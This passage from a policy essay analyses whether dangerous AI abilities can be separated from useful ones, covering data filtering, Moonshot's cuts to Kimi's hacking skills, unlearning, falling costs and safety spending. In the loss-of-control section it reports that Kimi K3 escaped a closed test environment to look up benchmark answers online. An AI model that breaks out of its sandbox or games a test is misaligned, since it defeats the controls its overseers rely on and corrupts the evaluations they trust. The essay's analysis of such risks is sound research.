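For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with general capability, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. This is the "safetywashing" in the paper's title. The bottom three rows matter more for targeted policy because they show that, in 2024, more capable models could almost always answer more questions about dangerous subjects too.

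These correlations have limits. They compare rankings, so they don't show how much the hazard rises, which is what elasticity measures. The weapons questions are multiple-choice and cover harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind, and knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Some of the link may also come from test-taking skill, since a later team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. The correlations also describe models as developers had built them up to 2024, and a developer who tried to break the link might succeed.

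A Chinese model released in 2026 seemed at first to show that useful abilities could advance without dangerous ones, even without any deliberate effort to separate them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, but its hacking skills were far behind in a British test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The American standards agency NIST measured a similar gap. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models best at hacking reached step 28.5.

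But K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the gap to allegations that Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If either explanation is right, K3 is poor evidence that hacking can be separated from useful skills. Developers have produced better evidence by deliberately changing a model and comparing it with an unchanged copy.

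### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Leaving dangerous information out of a model's training data makes it harder to get that information from the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without biology that might help someone make a weapon. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

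The filter worked in two stages. A keyword search flagged documents that contained several suspicious terms and cleared the rest, about 92 percent of the text, with very little computation. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then selected which flagged documents to drop. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document.

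On questions where the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtered models still resisted learning the dangerous material after the team deliberately retrained them on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, over ten times what protections added after training could withstand. This durability matters most for models with open weights, because the developer can't take them back after release.

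O'Brien and colleagues drew their questions from the same test of biological knowledge that Ren and colleagues used. The strong link between capability and knowledge of dangerous biology therefore came at least partly from the training data, and a developer can weaken it with little loss of useful abilities.

Most of that loss affects a few users. The measure of general knowledge left out four subjects close to the filtered material, including virology and medical genomics, and a vaccine researcher may need much of what the filter removes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for an encyclopaedia. One drops only the articles classed as biology, so it misses related facts in articles on medicine and chemistry. The other also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the model loses a great deal of harmless knowledge.

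Two newer techniques try to remove dangerous abilities more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of each document. This reduced unwanted abilities as much as dropping whole documents did, with less damage to the wanted ones, and the classifiers that choose the tokens use a small fraction of training compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* keeps the text but steers what the model learns from it into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. What the model learned from unlabelled dangerous text also went mostly into the reserved set, so the method should tolerate some labelling mistakes.

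Filtering has had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions an implementation that proved ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and warns of high costs, errors and damage to the quality of very large datasets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the computation required the main limitation of the approach.

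The filter uses under 1 percent of training compute, but that figure covers only running it for a model the developer was about to train anyway. A developer who finds a gap in the filter afterwards may have to train the model again.

Filtered models can also use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their own models. The researchers point out, though, that a person with such a tool could read the material without AI. How much a filter achieves therefore depends on whether the hard part is finding the information or understanding it.

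### The Kimi result

The best evidence on hacking comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, which Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot's engineers noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that they traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

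Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, while K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is still very capable at hacking.

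General ability rose much less over the same period. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming projects, the score rose from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent for K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That is a gain of about 9 percent, compared with 143 percent for hacking even after the cuts. These gains put the hazard elasticity at about 15, but this is a rough figure, because a harder or easier set of questions would change it and test scores don't measure the probability of harm. Still, the comparison shows that a modest improvement in useful work can come with a very large one in a dangerous skill.

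Filtering did much less here than in biology, perhaps partly because of timing. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot applied the filter after the model had already learned a great deal. The nature of the skill probably matters more. Facts about viruses appear in documents that a filter can recognise, whereas finding a flaw in a program takes the same close reading of code as fixing one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. The Kimi result suggests that hacking ability can, although the filter may have missed some security material.

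The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. To measure how much useful skill the cuts removed, Moonshot would have to compare that score with the uncut version's.

Moonshot's stated aim was that its open models should not push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Both positions are reasonable, but the first allows the limit to rise as other companies release more capable models.

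### Removing knowledge afterwards

After training a model, a developer can try to suppress part of what it knows, which researchers call *unlearning*. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the stronger unlearning methods. Circuit breaking gives a finished model extra training that scrambles its internal processing of dangerous topics but not of other topics.

The two approaches did about equally well on ordinary tests and had similarly minor effects on general ability. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and filtering did slightly better when the models couldn't see the answer choices. Circuit breaking also made up for filtering's weakness by stopping models from using dangerous information that somebody had supplied.

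Unlearning was much less durable. Companies often train open models further on their own documents, and even harmless training of this kind soon removed the protection. Unlearning therefore suits a model that stays on its developer's computers better than one anybody can download and modify. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, although no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

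O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the dangerous knowledge with false information by training filtered models on papers that another AI had rewritten to be wrong. This often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology, possibly because they still learned from the fake papers how the subject sounds. If a law required developers to show that they had applied some removal technique, they could therefore comply without making the model any safer. It would be better to require a test of what the finished model can do.

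### Filtering requests and answers

Developers of closed models can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and check how people use it. A separate filter, often a smaller AI model, reads each request and each answer and blocks the ones that look dangerous. When a new danger appears, the developer can update the filter without retraining the main model. Once a model's weights are public, users can run it without the filter.

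If checking an exchange takes 5 percent as much computation as answering it, the developer pays for that extra computation for as long as the model is in service, whereas it pays to filter the training data only once. Mistaken refusals are often the larger problem, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the developer cuts the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.05 percent, the filter still blocks about 500 harmless requests, which make up 84 percent of all those it blocks.

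These refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as virologists and security testers. A bank looking for holes in its own software and a thief looking for the same holes may send almost identical requests. No filter can reliably tell the two requests apart from the text alone, because the difference is who is asking and who owns the software.

### Separation outside the model

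Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a simple equation from safety engineering:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In the formula "risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability", the multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. A chemical plant, for example, can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by standing further from the nearest town, or reduce vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, or making the model unlearn it, resembles using safer chemicals. A government can also reduce exposure and vulnerability, which doesn't require making the model less capable.

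Dangerous uses are most clearly separable from useful ones when they depend on a physical bottleneck. Someone who wants to build a virus needs materials as well as instructions, so DNA screening can stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice, without limiting how programmers or doctors use the same model. A purely digital attack doesn't require a comparable delivery that could be intercepted.

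Another approach is to limit who can use an ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons, out of a closed model and putting it in a separate database that the model may consult only for trusted users. Filtered models can still use information supplied to them, which is usually a weakness, but here it lets vaccine researchers use the information that was filtered out. Staged access to models with strong hacking skills applies the same idea. Somebody has to decide who counts as trusted, and small firms and foreign researchers may find it harder to qualify.

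Growth can also come from wider use of existing models. Suppose a fifth of office workers use a model that saves them 10 percent of their time. If two-fifths used it, the total saving would double, just as it would if a new model saved the original users 20 percent. Wider use doesn't require a more capable model, so it doesn't give anyone a dangerous ability that nobody had before.

Encouraging adoption of existing AI models does not fully separate their benefits from their dangers. Adoption gives more attackers whatever help those models can offer, and it brings in revenue that AI companies can spend on training the next frontier model. A government that wants growth without more capable frontier models would do best to spread models that have passed tests for dangerous abilities, through services whose operators can filter requests.

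### How falling costs wear separation away

A safeguard on today's best model protects people only until somebody can get the same ability elsewhere. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate how quickly that happens. In their study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

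The rate varies with the subject and with how new the level of performance is. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates range even more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics tests, and of 10- to 1,000-fold in the price of AI text at a given level of performance.

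These figures allow a rough calculation of how long a safeguard lasts. If it makes a dangerous ability *k* times as expensive, and costs fall by a factor of *r* a year, the ability is back at its old price after

delay = ln(k) / ln(r) years

| Annual fall in cost | Delay if the safeguard raises the cost 10-fold | Delay if it raises the cost 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (a new ability) | 6 months | 13 months |
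| 13-fold (the average) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold (after two years) | 18 months | 36 months |

Making the safeguard ten times as strong adds only 11 months at the average rate. The calculation assumes that dangerous abilities get cheaper as fast as a given test score does, and it counts the cost of running a model but not of training one. A filter that everybody used would last longer, because an attacker would have to train a model without it.

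On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent, higher than the released K3.1 Pro. An attacker could choose DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's restraint reduced the overall danger by less than it reduced the danger of its own model. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either, since the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

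Cheaper AI helps defenders too, since a hospital can afford to check far more of its software when each check costs a thirteenth as much. But it weakens any safeguard that relies on a dangerous ability being expensive or rare. DNA screening stays useful for longer, because a cheaper model doesn't help an attacker bypass checks on DNA orders.

### A short test of separability

Before relying on a targeted measure, a government could ask four questions about the hazard:

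- Does causing the harm take knowledge or skills that most useful work does not need?
- Does the separation last when people customise the model or connect it to other tools?
- Does the harm depend on something outside the model that a government or company can control?
- Would the protection still work if the ability cost a hundredth as much, as it might in about two years?

| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
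|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct knowledge or skills | Largely | Only partly, because hacking overlaps with programming | Hardly, because useful agents also need to plan and persist |
| Lasts after changes to the model | Mostly, if developers filter the training data | Little to preserve, since most of the skill survives filtering | No proven method |
| Control outside the model | Orders for DNA and access to laboratories | Access to closed models; faster patching | Isolated computers and limits on what the system may do |
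| Works at a hundredth of the cost | Physical controls do; filters only if nearly all developers use them | Access limits do not; patching may | Only if every operator applies the limits |

Dangerous abilities are easiest to separate from useful ones in the case of biological misuse. A developer can filter training data to remove much of the relevant knowledge without harming most users, and an attacker still needs materials. But the evidence for filtering comes from small models and written questions, so a government would be unwise to give up physical controls just because developers promised to filter their data.

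For cyber misuse, governments have more reason to work on access and defence than to expect developers to build models that program very well but can't hack. Moonshot's result is only one case, and trying to remove hacking ability from the start of training might achieve more, but it would probably also remove skills that defenders need to find and repair flaws.

Loss of control is the hardest danger to separate from useful abilities, because it comes from how a system uses ordinary ones. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The same tendency to work around obstacles makes an agent useful when a program crashes or a website changes. Leaving a topic out of the training data wouldn't remove this tendency, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is less effective against narrow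 behaviours. Developers can restrict which computers, accounts and websites a system may use, but each restriction also rules out some useful work. The trade-off between growth and safety is therefore much more direct here than in biology.

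## Pairing general support with instruments that steer it

Separating a hazard from useful abilities helps a government only if it has a policy that acts on the hazard and leaves growth mostly alone. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) started with the employment a government wants and looked for the tax rates that would produce it, whereas forecasters usually take tax rates as given and predict employment. Each target is a condition the government has to meet by adjusting its instruments, so a government with two independent goals needs at least two independent instruments. This is *Tinbergen's rule*. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* applies it to central banks and finds that a bank using a single instrument to pursue both an inflation target and an employment target will generally miss both.

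Suppose a government has a single dial that speeds up or slows down AI. Each notch towards faster adds 1 percent to national income and 2 percent to the hazard rate. The government wants 3 percent more income and no extra hazard. Turning the dial up three notches meets the income target but raises the hazard rate by 6 percent. Leaving it alone avoids the extra hazard but adds no income, and any setting in between misses both targets.

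Now add a safety measure. Each unit of it lowers the hazard by 2 percent and costs 0.25 percent of income. Four notches of speed and four units of safety meet both targets, because income rises by 4 percent and loses 1, while the hazard rises by 8 percent and loses 8. (Adding percentages like this is roughly right for small changes.)

The government has to choose the two settings together. If an economics ministry set the dial at three notches and left the hazard to a safety office, the office would need three units of its measure, and income would be only 2.25 percent higher. The second instrument also has to work differently from the first. A tax on all data centres would add nothing if it lowered income by 1 percent for every 2 percent it cut from the hazard, since turning back the dial does the same.

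A single policy instrument that controls the overall pace of technology can promote both growth and safety only while technology is advancing more slowly than the safest rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. Above that rate, it can at best compromise between the two.

### Lessons from clean energy

Economists have studied how to combine support with restraint in energy policy. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can use clean or dirty machines. Scientists choose which kind to improve, and they go where they expect more profit. Economists call this *directed technical change*. In the model, the expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, equals

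relative chance of success × price effect × market size effect × productivity effect

The price effect draws scientists to the less advanced technology, whose scarce output sells for more. The market size effect draws them to the sector that employs more people. The productivity effect draws them to the technology that is already ahead, because each invention builds on earlier ones. If clean and dirty energy can easily replace each other, market size and productivity outweigh price, so scientists keep improving whichever technology leads. Fossil fuels start in the lead, and without intervention their lead grows until the environment collapses.

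A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists prefer to work on it even without the subsidy, and the government can stop paying. Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. The thresholds below use the paper's calibration.

| Relation between clean and dirty inputs | What prevents disaster |
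|---|---|
| Strong substitutes (ε of 1.5 or more) | A temporary research subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Weak substitutes (ε between 1 and 1.5) | Permanent intervention |
| Complements (ε below 1) | An end to long-run growth |

The best policy also includes a carbon tax. The tax cuts emissions from machines in use today, and the subsidy influences what scientists invent. A carbon tax alone could do both, since it makes dirty research less profitable, but it would have to be much higher. In one simulation, it starts 40 times as high as it would alongside a subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that relying on the tax alone costs between 1.02 and 3.15 percent of consumption, depending on ε and on how much people discount the future.

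Delay can cost more, because scientists use the time to extend dirty technology's lead. Waiting ten years costs 8.5 percent of consumption if the inputs are close substitutes and people care a great deal about the future, but only 0.04 percent if neither is true.

There is evidence that prices redirect research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues studied car-industry patents across 80 countries. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before.

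### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The equivalent pair for AI would be a subsidy for safety research and a charge on harm. The case for the subsidy is fairly good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, partly because of its high upfront costs.

The charge is harder to design for AI than for carbon. A tax official can calculate the carbon in a tonne of coal before anyone burns it, but nobody can measure how much a particular AI model adds to the chance of a pandemic. Governments therefore have to charge for something they can observe, such as a failed audit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety without using public money. They also make AI less profitable for the firms that adopt it, which might slow adoption.

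Charging for use is easier. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the text or other output that a customer buys from a model. They want it to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers, and they acknowledge that it could stifle innovation. The tax would be poorly targeted at preventing catastrophe. A vaccine designer and a bioterrorist would pay the same rate, so its effect would be much like slowing AI in general.

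A deeper problem is that monitoring tools don't replace AI agents the way solar farms can replace coal plants. They make agents safer and probably encourage people to use them more. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which scientists can either make machines more productive or make the same machines less polluting. In that case, research subsidies still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they slow long-run growth by drawing scientists away from work on productivity.

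This version fits most AI safety research better than the optimistic one. A government that subsidises safety for five years shouldn't expect the market to take over when the subsidy ends. The optimistic version applies where a safer system can do the same job, for example if a narrow model for drug design could replace a general agent with access to a laboratory.

### Changing the order of inventions

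*Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Even if nobody can prevent a dangerous technology, society may be able to develop protection against it first.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They proposed delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies, such as AI monitors, make a dangerous technology less harmful. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from it. Substitutes, such as low-emission power, provide similar benefits with less danger.

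The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and repeat this in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Foresight is particularly hard when the protection depends on the same capability as the danger. For example, defenders can't use AI to find and repair software flaws until AI is good at finding them, so delaying that ability delays repairs as well as attacks.

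In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularised a more optimistic version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. It puts most effort into building defences quickly and relatively little into holding back other technology.

The Institute for Progress applied this kind of thinking in its 2025 advice to the White House. It proposed prizes and purchase commitments for better interpretability methods, tamper-resistant chip enclosures, and a pilot data centre secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. It also proposed a large programme to use AI for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has no bugs. It took people five years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. If AI made such proofs routine, programmers could rule out whole classes of flaws instead of patching them one at a time.

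Governments can also use compute to steer AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests subsidising the compute that defenders need to run AI models. Officials could require anyone who builds a mainly defensive tool on subsidised compute to release it publicly.

### When protective research is also dangerous

Protective and dangerous research often overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to customers and criminals. A government could therefore pay for safety research and get faster AI development instead.

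Funders can choose projects that improve safety with little effect on general capability. Tamper-resistant chip enclosures, for example, do not make a model smarter. For less obvious cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting a method's effect on general capability, which helps funders compare projects. Where safety and capability gains cannot be separated, as in much of cybersecurity, a government can influence who gets the results. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches to help defenders get a powerful tool before attackers do: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default.

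*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism about defensive acceleration. A country that relies on defences while leaving AI mostly unregulated must be able to stop every weapon of mass destruction that AI might help somebody build. Even a perfect vaccine programme would not stop an attack by other means. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that defence takes more resources and coordination than attack. These are good reasons not to depend on defensive technology alone, but weaker reasons not to fund it alongside other measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* itself accepts that defensive technology may avoid some of the risks.

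### An illustration: how much protection offsets how much growth

A simple calculation shows when a targeted measure can cancel the hazard that growth adds. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that general AI capability rises by a share *a*, and that the hazard elasticity is *e*. A safety measure covers a portion *c* of the hazard and removes a share *m* of what it covers. The hazard then changes by the factor

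(1 + ea)(1 − cm)

If capability rises by 20 percent, *e* is 1, and the measure covers the whole hazard, then the factor is 1.2 × (1 − m). To keep the hazard constant, *m* must be about 17 percent. The table gives the required share for other cases with the same rise in capability.

| Hazard elasticity (*e*) | Portion covered (*c*) | Share the measure must remove (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 17% |
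| 1 | 25% | 67% |
| 2 | 100% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 114%, which is impossible |

In the last case, even a perfect measure leaves the hazard 5 percent higher than before, so spending more on that measure won't be enough. Adding a second measure that covers a different quarter of the hazard could be. If each measure removed 60 percent of its quarter, the hazard would end up 2 percent lower than it started.

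Growth also continues after the government introduces a measure. If capability rises by 20 percent every year and *e* is 1, a measure that covers everything must remove 60 percent of the hazard by the fifth year and 84 percent by the tenth to keep it at its starting level. Attackers may also switch to routes the measure doesn't cover, which lowers *c*.

The formula also helps assess research that improves both safety and capability. Suppose a safety project removes 10 percent of a hazard but raises general capability by 2 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the hazard still falls by about 8 percent, but with an elasticity of 15, the rough figure for hacking from Moonshot's scores, it rises by 17 percent. Whether the project is a good investment could therefore depend on the hazard.

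Nobody has reliable values of *e* and *c* for a real policy, so the calculation is most useful for ruling out policies that would fail even on generous assumptions. Keeping the hazard constant is also a modest goal, since any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

### Support with conditions

A government can promote both growth and safety through *conditional support*, which means offering subsidies, fast permits, compute or contracts only to firms that accept security and testing requirements. IFP's proposal for Special Compute Zones is a detailed example. Companies would be able to quickly build AI data centres of at least 5 gigawatts in these zones. Suitable sites include federal land and retired coal plants.

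The government would shorten environmental reviews, partly through emergency and national-security exemptions. It would help finance new power plants and give the zones priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models from theft and their buildings from sabotage, even by a hostile state.

IFP argues that companies underinvest in strong security because they are racing each other, and one that pays for it alone risks falling behind. If that security costs $300 million and opening a data centre a year early is worth $1 billion, a company that would never have bought the security otherwise gains $700 million from a deal that offers the early opening in return.

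A company has reason to accept a zone's security rules only if the zone lets it open sooner than it could elsewhere. Shortening reviews for everybody removes that advantage, so general deregulation can weaken the government's bargaining power. Officials also can't take back a year of saved construction time if the company later neglects security. They would have more influence if they tied the conditions to something that continues, such as government contracts.

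Special Compute Zones would also cover only part of the danger. Better security makes it harder for a foreign state to steal a model, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing it. The new data centres would also help companies build more capable models. In the formula, the policy might raise *a* considerably while its security rules have a small *c*. Requiring tests for dangerous abilities would increase the coverage.

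Conditions also need workable standards. IFP would start from existing American rules for defence contractors and government cloud services. It concedes that these rules don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, so it would have officials help companies directly with security design, staff vetting and trial break-ins.

IFP also wants to offer prizes for open-weight models whose developers can prove that the models contain no back doors, meaning hidden changes that alter how a model behaves. But IFP says nobody has a reliable way to detect back doors, so the government would need to fund the development of a test before it could sensibly offer the prizes.

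### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head. If spending removed the whole risk, that would be worth about 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years.

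To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derives a formula in which *s* is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious figure. With a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

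In the full model, the baseline risk is 1 percent and occurs once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model counts only people alive today, except in the last row of the table.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
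| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

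However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, a benefit worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft seems to count ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. If all ten years of costs are counted, the baseline assumptions justify no spending. A risk of 5 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, justifies spending about 8 percent of GDP a year.

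This correction lowers every figure in the table, but it doesn't show that current spending is high enough. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The first projects may also be much more effective than the model assumes. In an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones called spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or $100 billion, "easy to justify". This recommendation is more cautious than the model's averages, but it still depends on finding enough useful work to fund.

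Other uses of the money may save more lives. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) presented Jones's results as evidence of a huge shortfall. A commenter replied that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the value Jones places on a life. That comparison matters to a donor who can give anywhere, but Jones follows the usual method for American safety rules, which is to estimate what the government should pay to protect its own citizens.

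Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. That would combine a charge with a subsidy, as in the clean-energy model, but the tax would also fall on harmless uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a laboratory divides its compute. The laboratory starts with 50 percent in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator in the model who wants more safety research must take compute from customers or from capability research.

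Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also leaves society exposed for longer at each level of technology and makes customers wait longer for improvements.

Gan applies the model to an 18-month period of rapid progress that, at full speed, would have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received in that period, and the laboratory does much of the extra safety work early, the chance falls to 51 percent. The same measures reduce a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. Also cutting capability research lowers either figure by less than one percentage point. These probabilities come from assumptions about the risk, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies.

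Capability research becomes the cheaper source if it already uses more than about 64 percent of the compute. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. A regulator should start with capability research at a laboratory like that.

Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless the safety research also advances capability. Enforcing the shares would be harder. Inspectors can count chips and distinguish training a model from serving customers, but they would have much more trouble telling safety research from capability research.

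## Targeted measures against biological and cyber misuse

Governments have gone further with narrow measures against biological and cyber misuse than against loss of control. This is partly because a software patch or an order for synthetic DNA is much easier for an inspector to recognise than safety research.

Measures against biological misuse apply at several stages. AI developers limit what their models will answer, and DNA suppliers check orders and customers, which makes an attack harder to prepare. Health agencies watch for unusual outbreaks, and vaccines, treatments and protective equipment limit the damage if an attack happens. The value of limiting a model's answers depends on how much they would help an attacker.

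### How much AI helps novices

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest uplift trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. The staff who graded the work didn't know who had used AI.

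Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

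These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered participants slightly or helped them a lot, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

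Novices gained far more from AI on biology problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

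The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people had not yet learned to get the most out of AI, so the same model could become more dangerous as its users gain practice. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used AI more did not grow cells more successfully, perhaps because the hard part was handling the cells rather than finding instructions.

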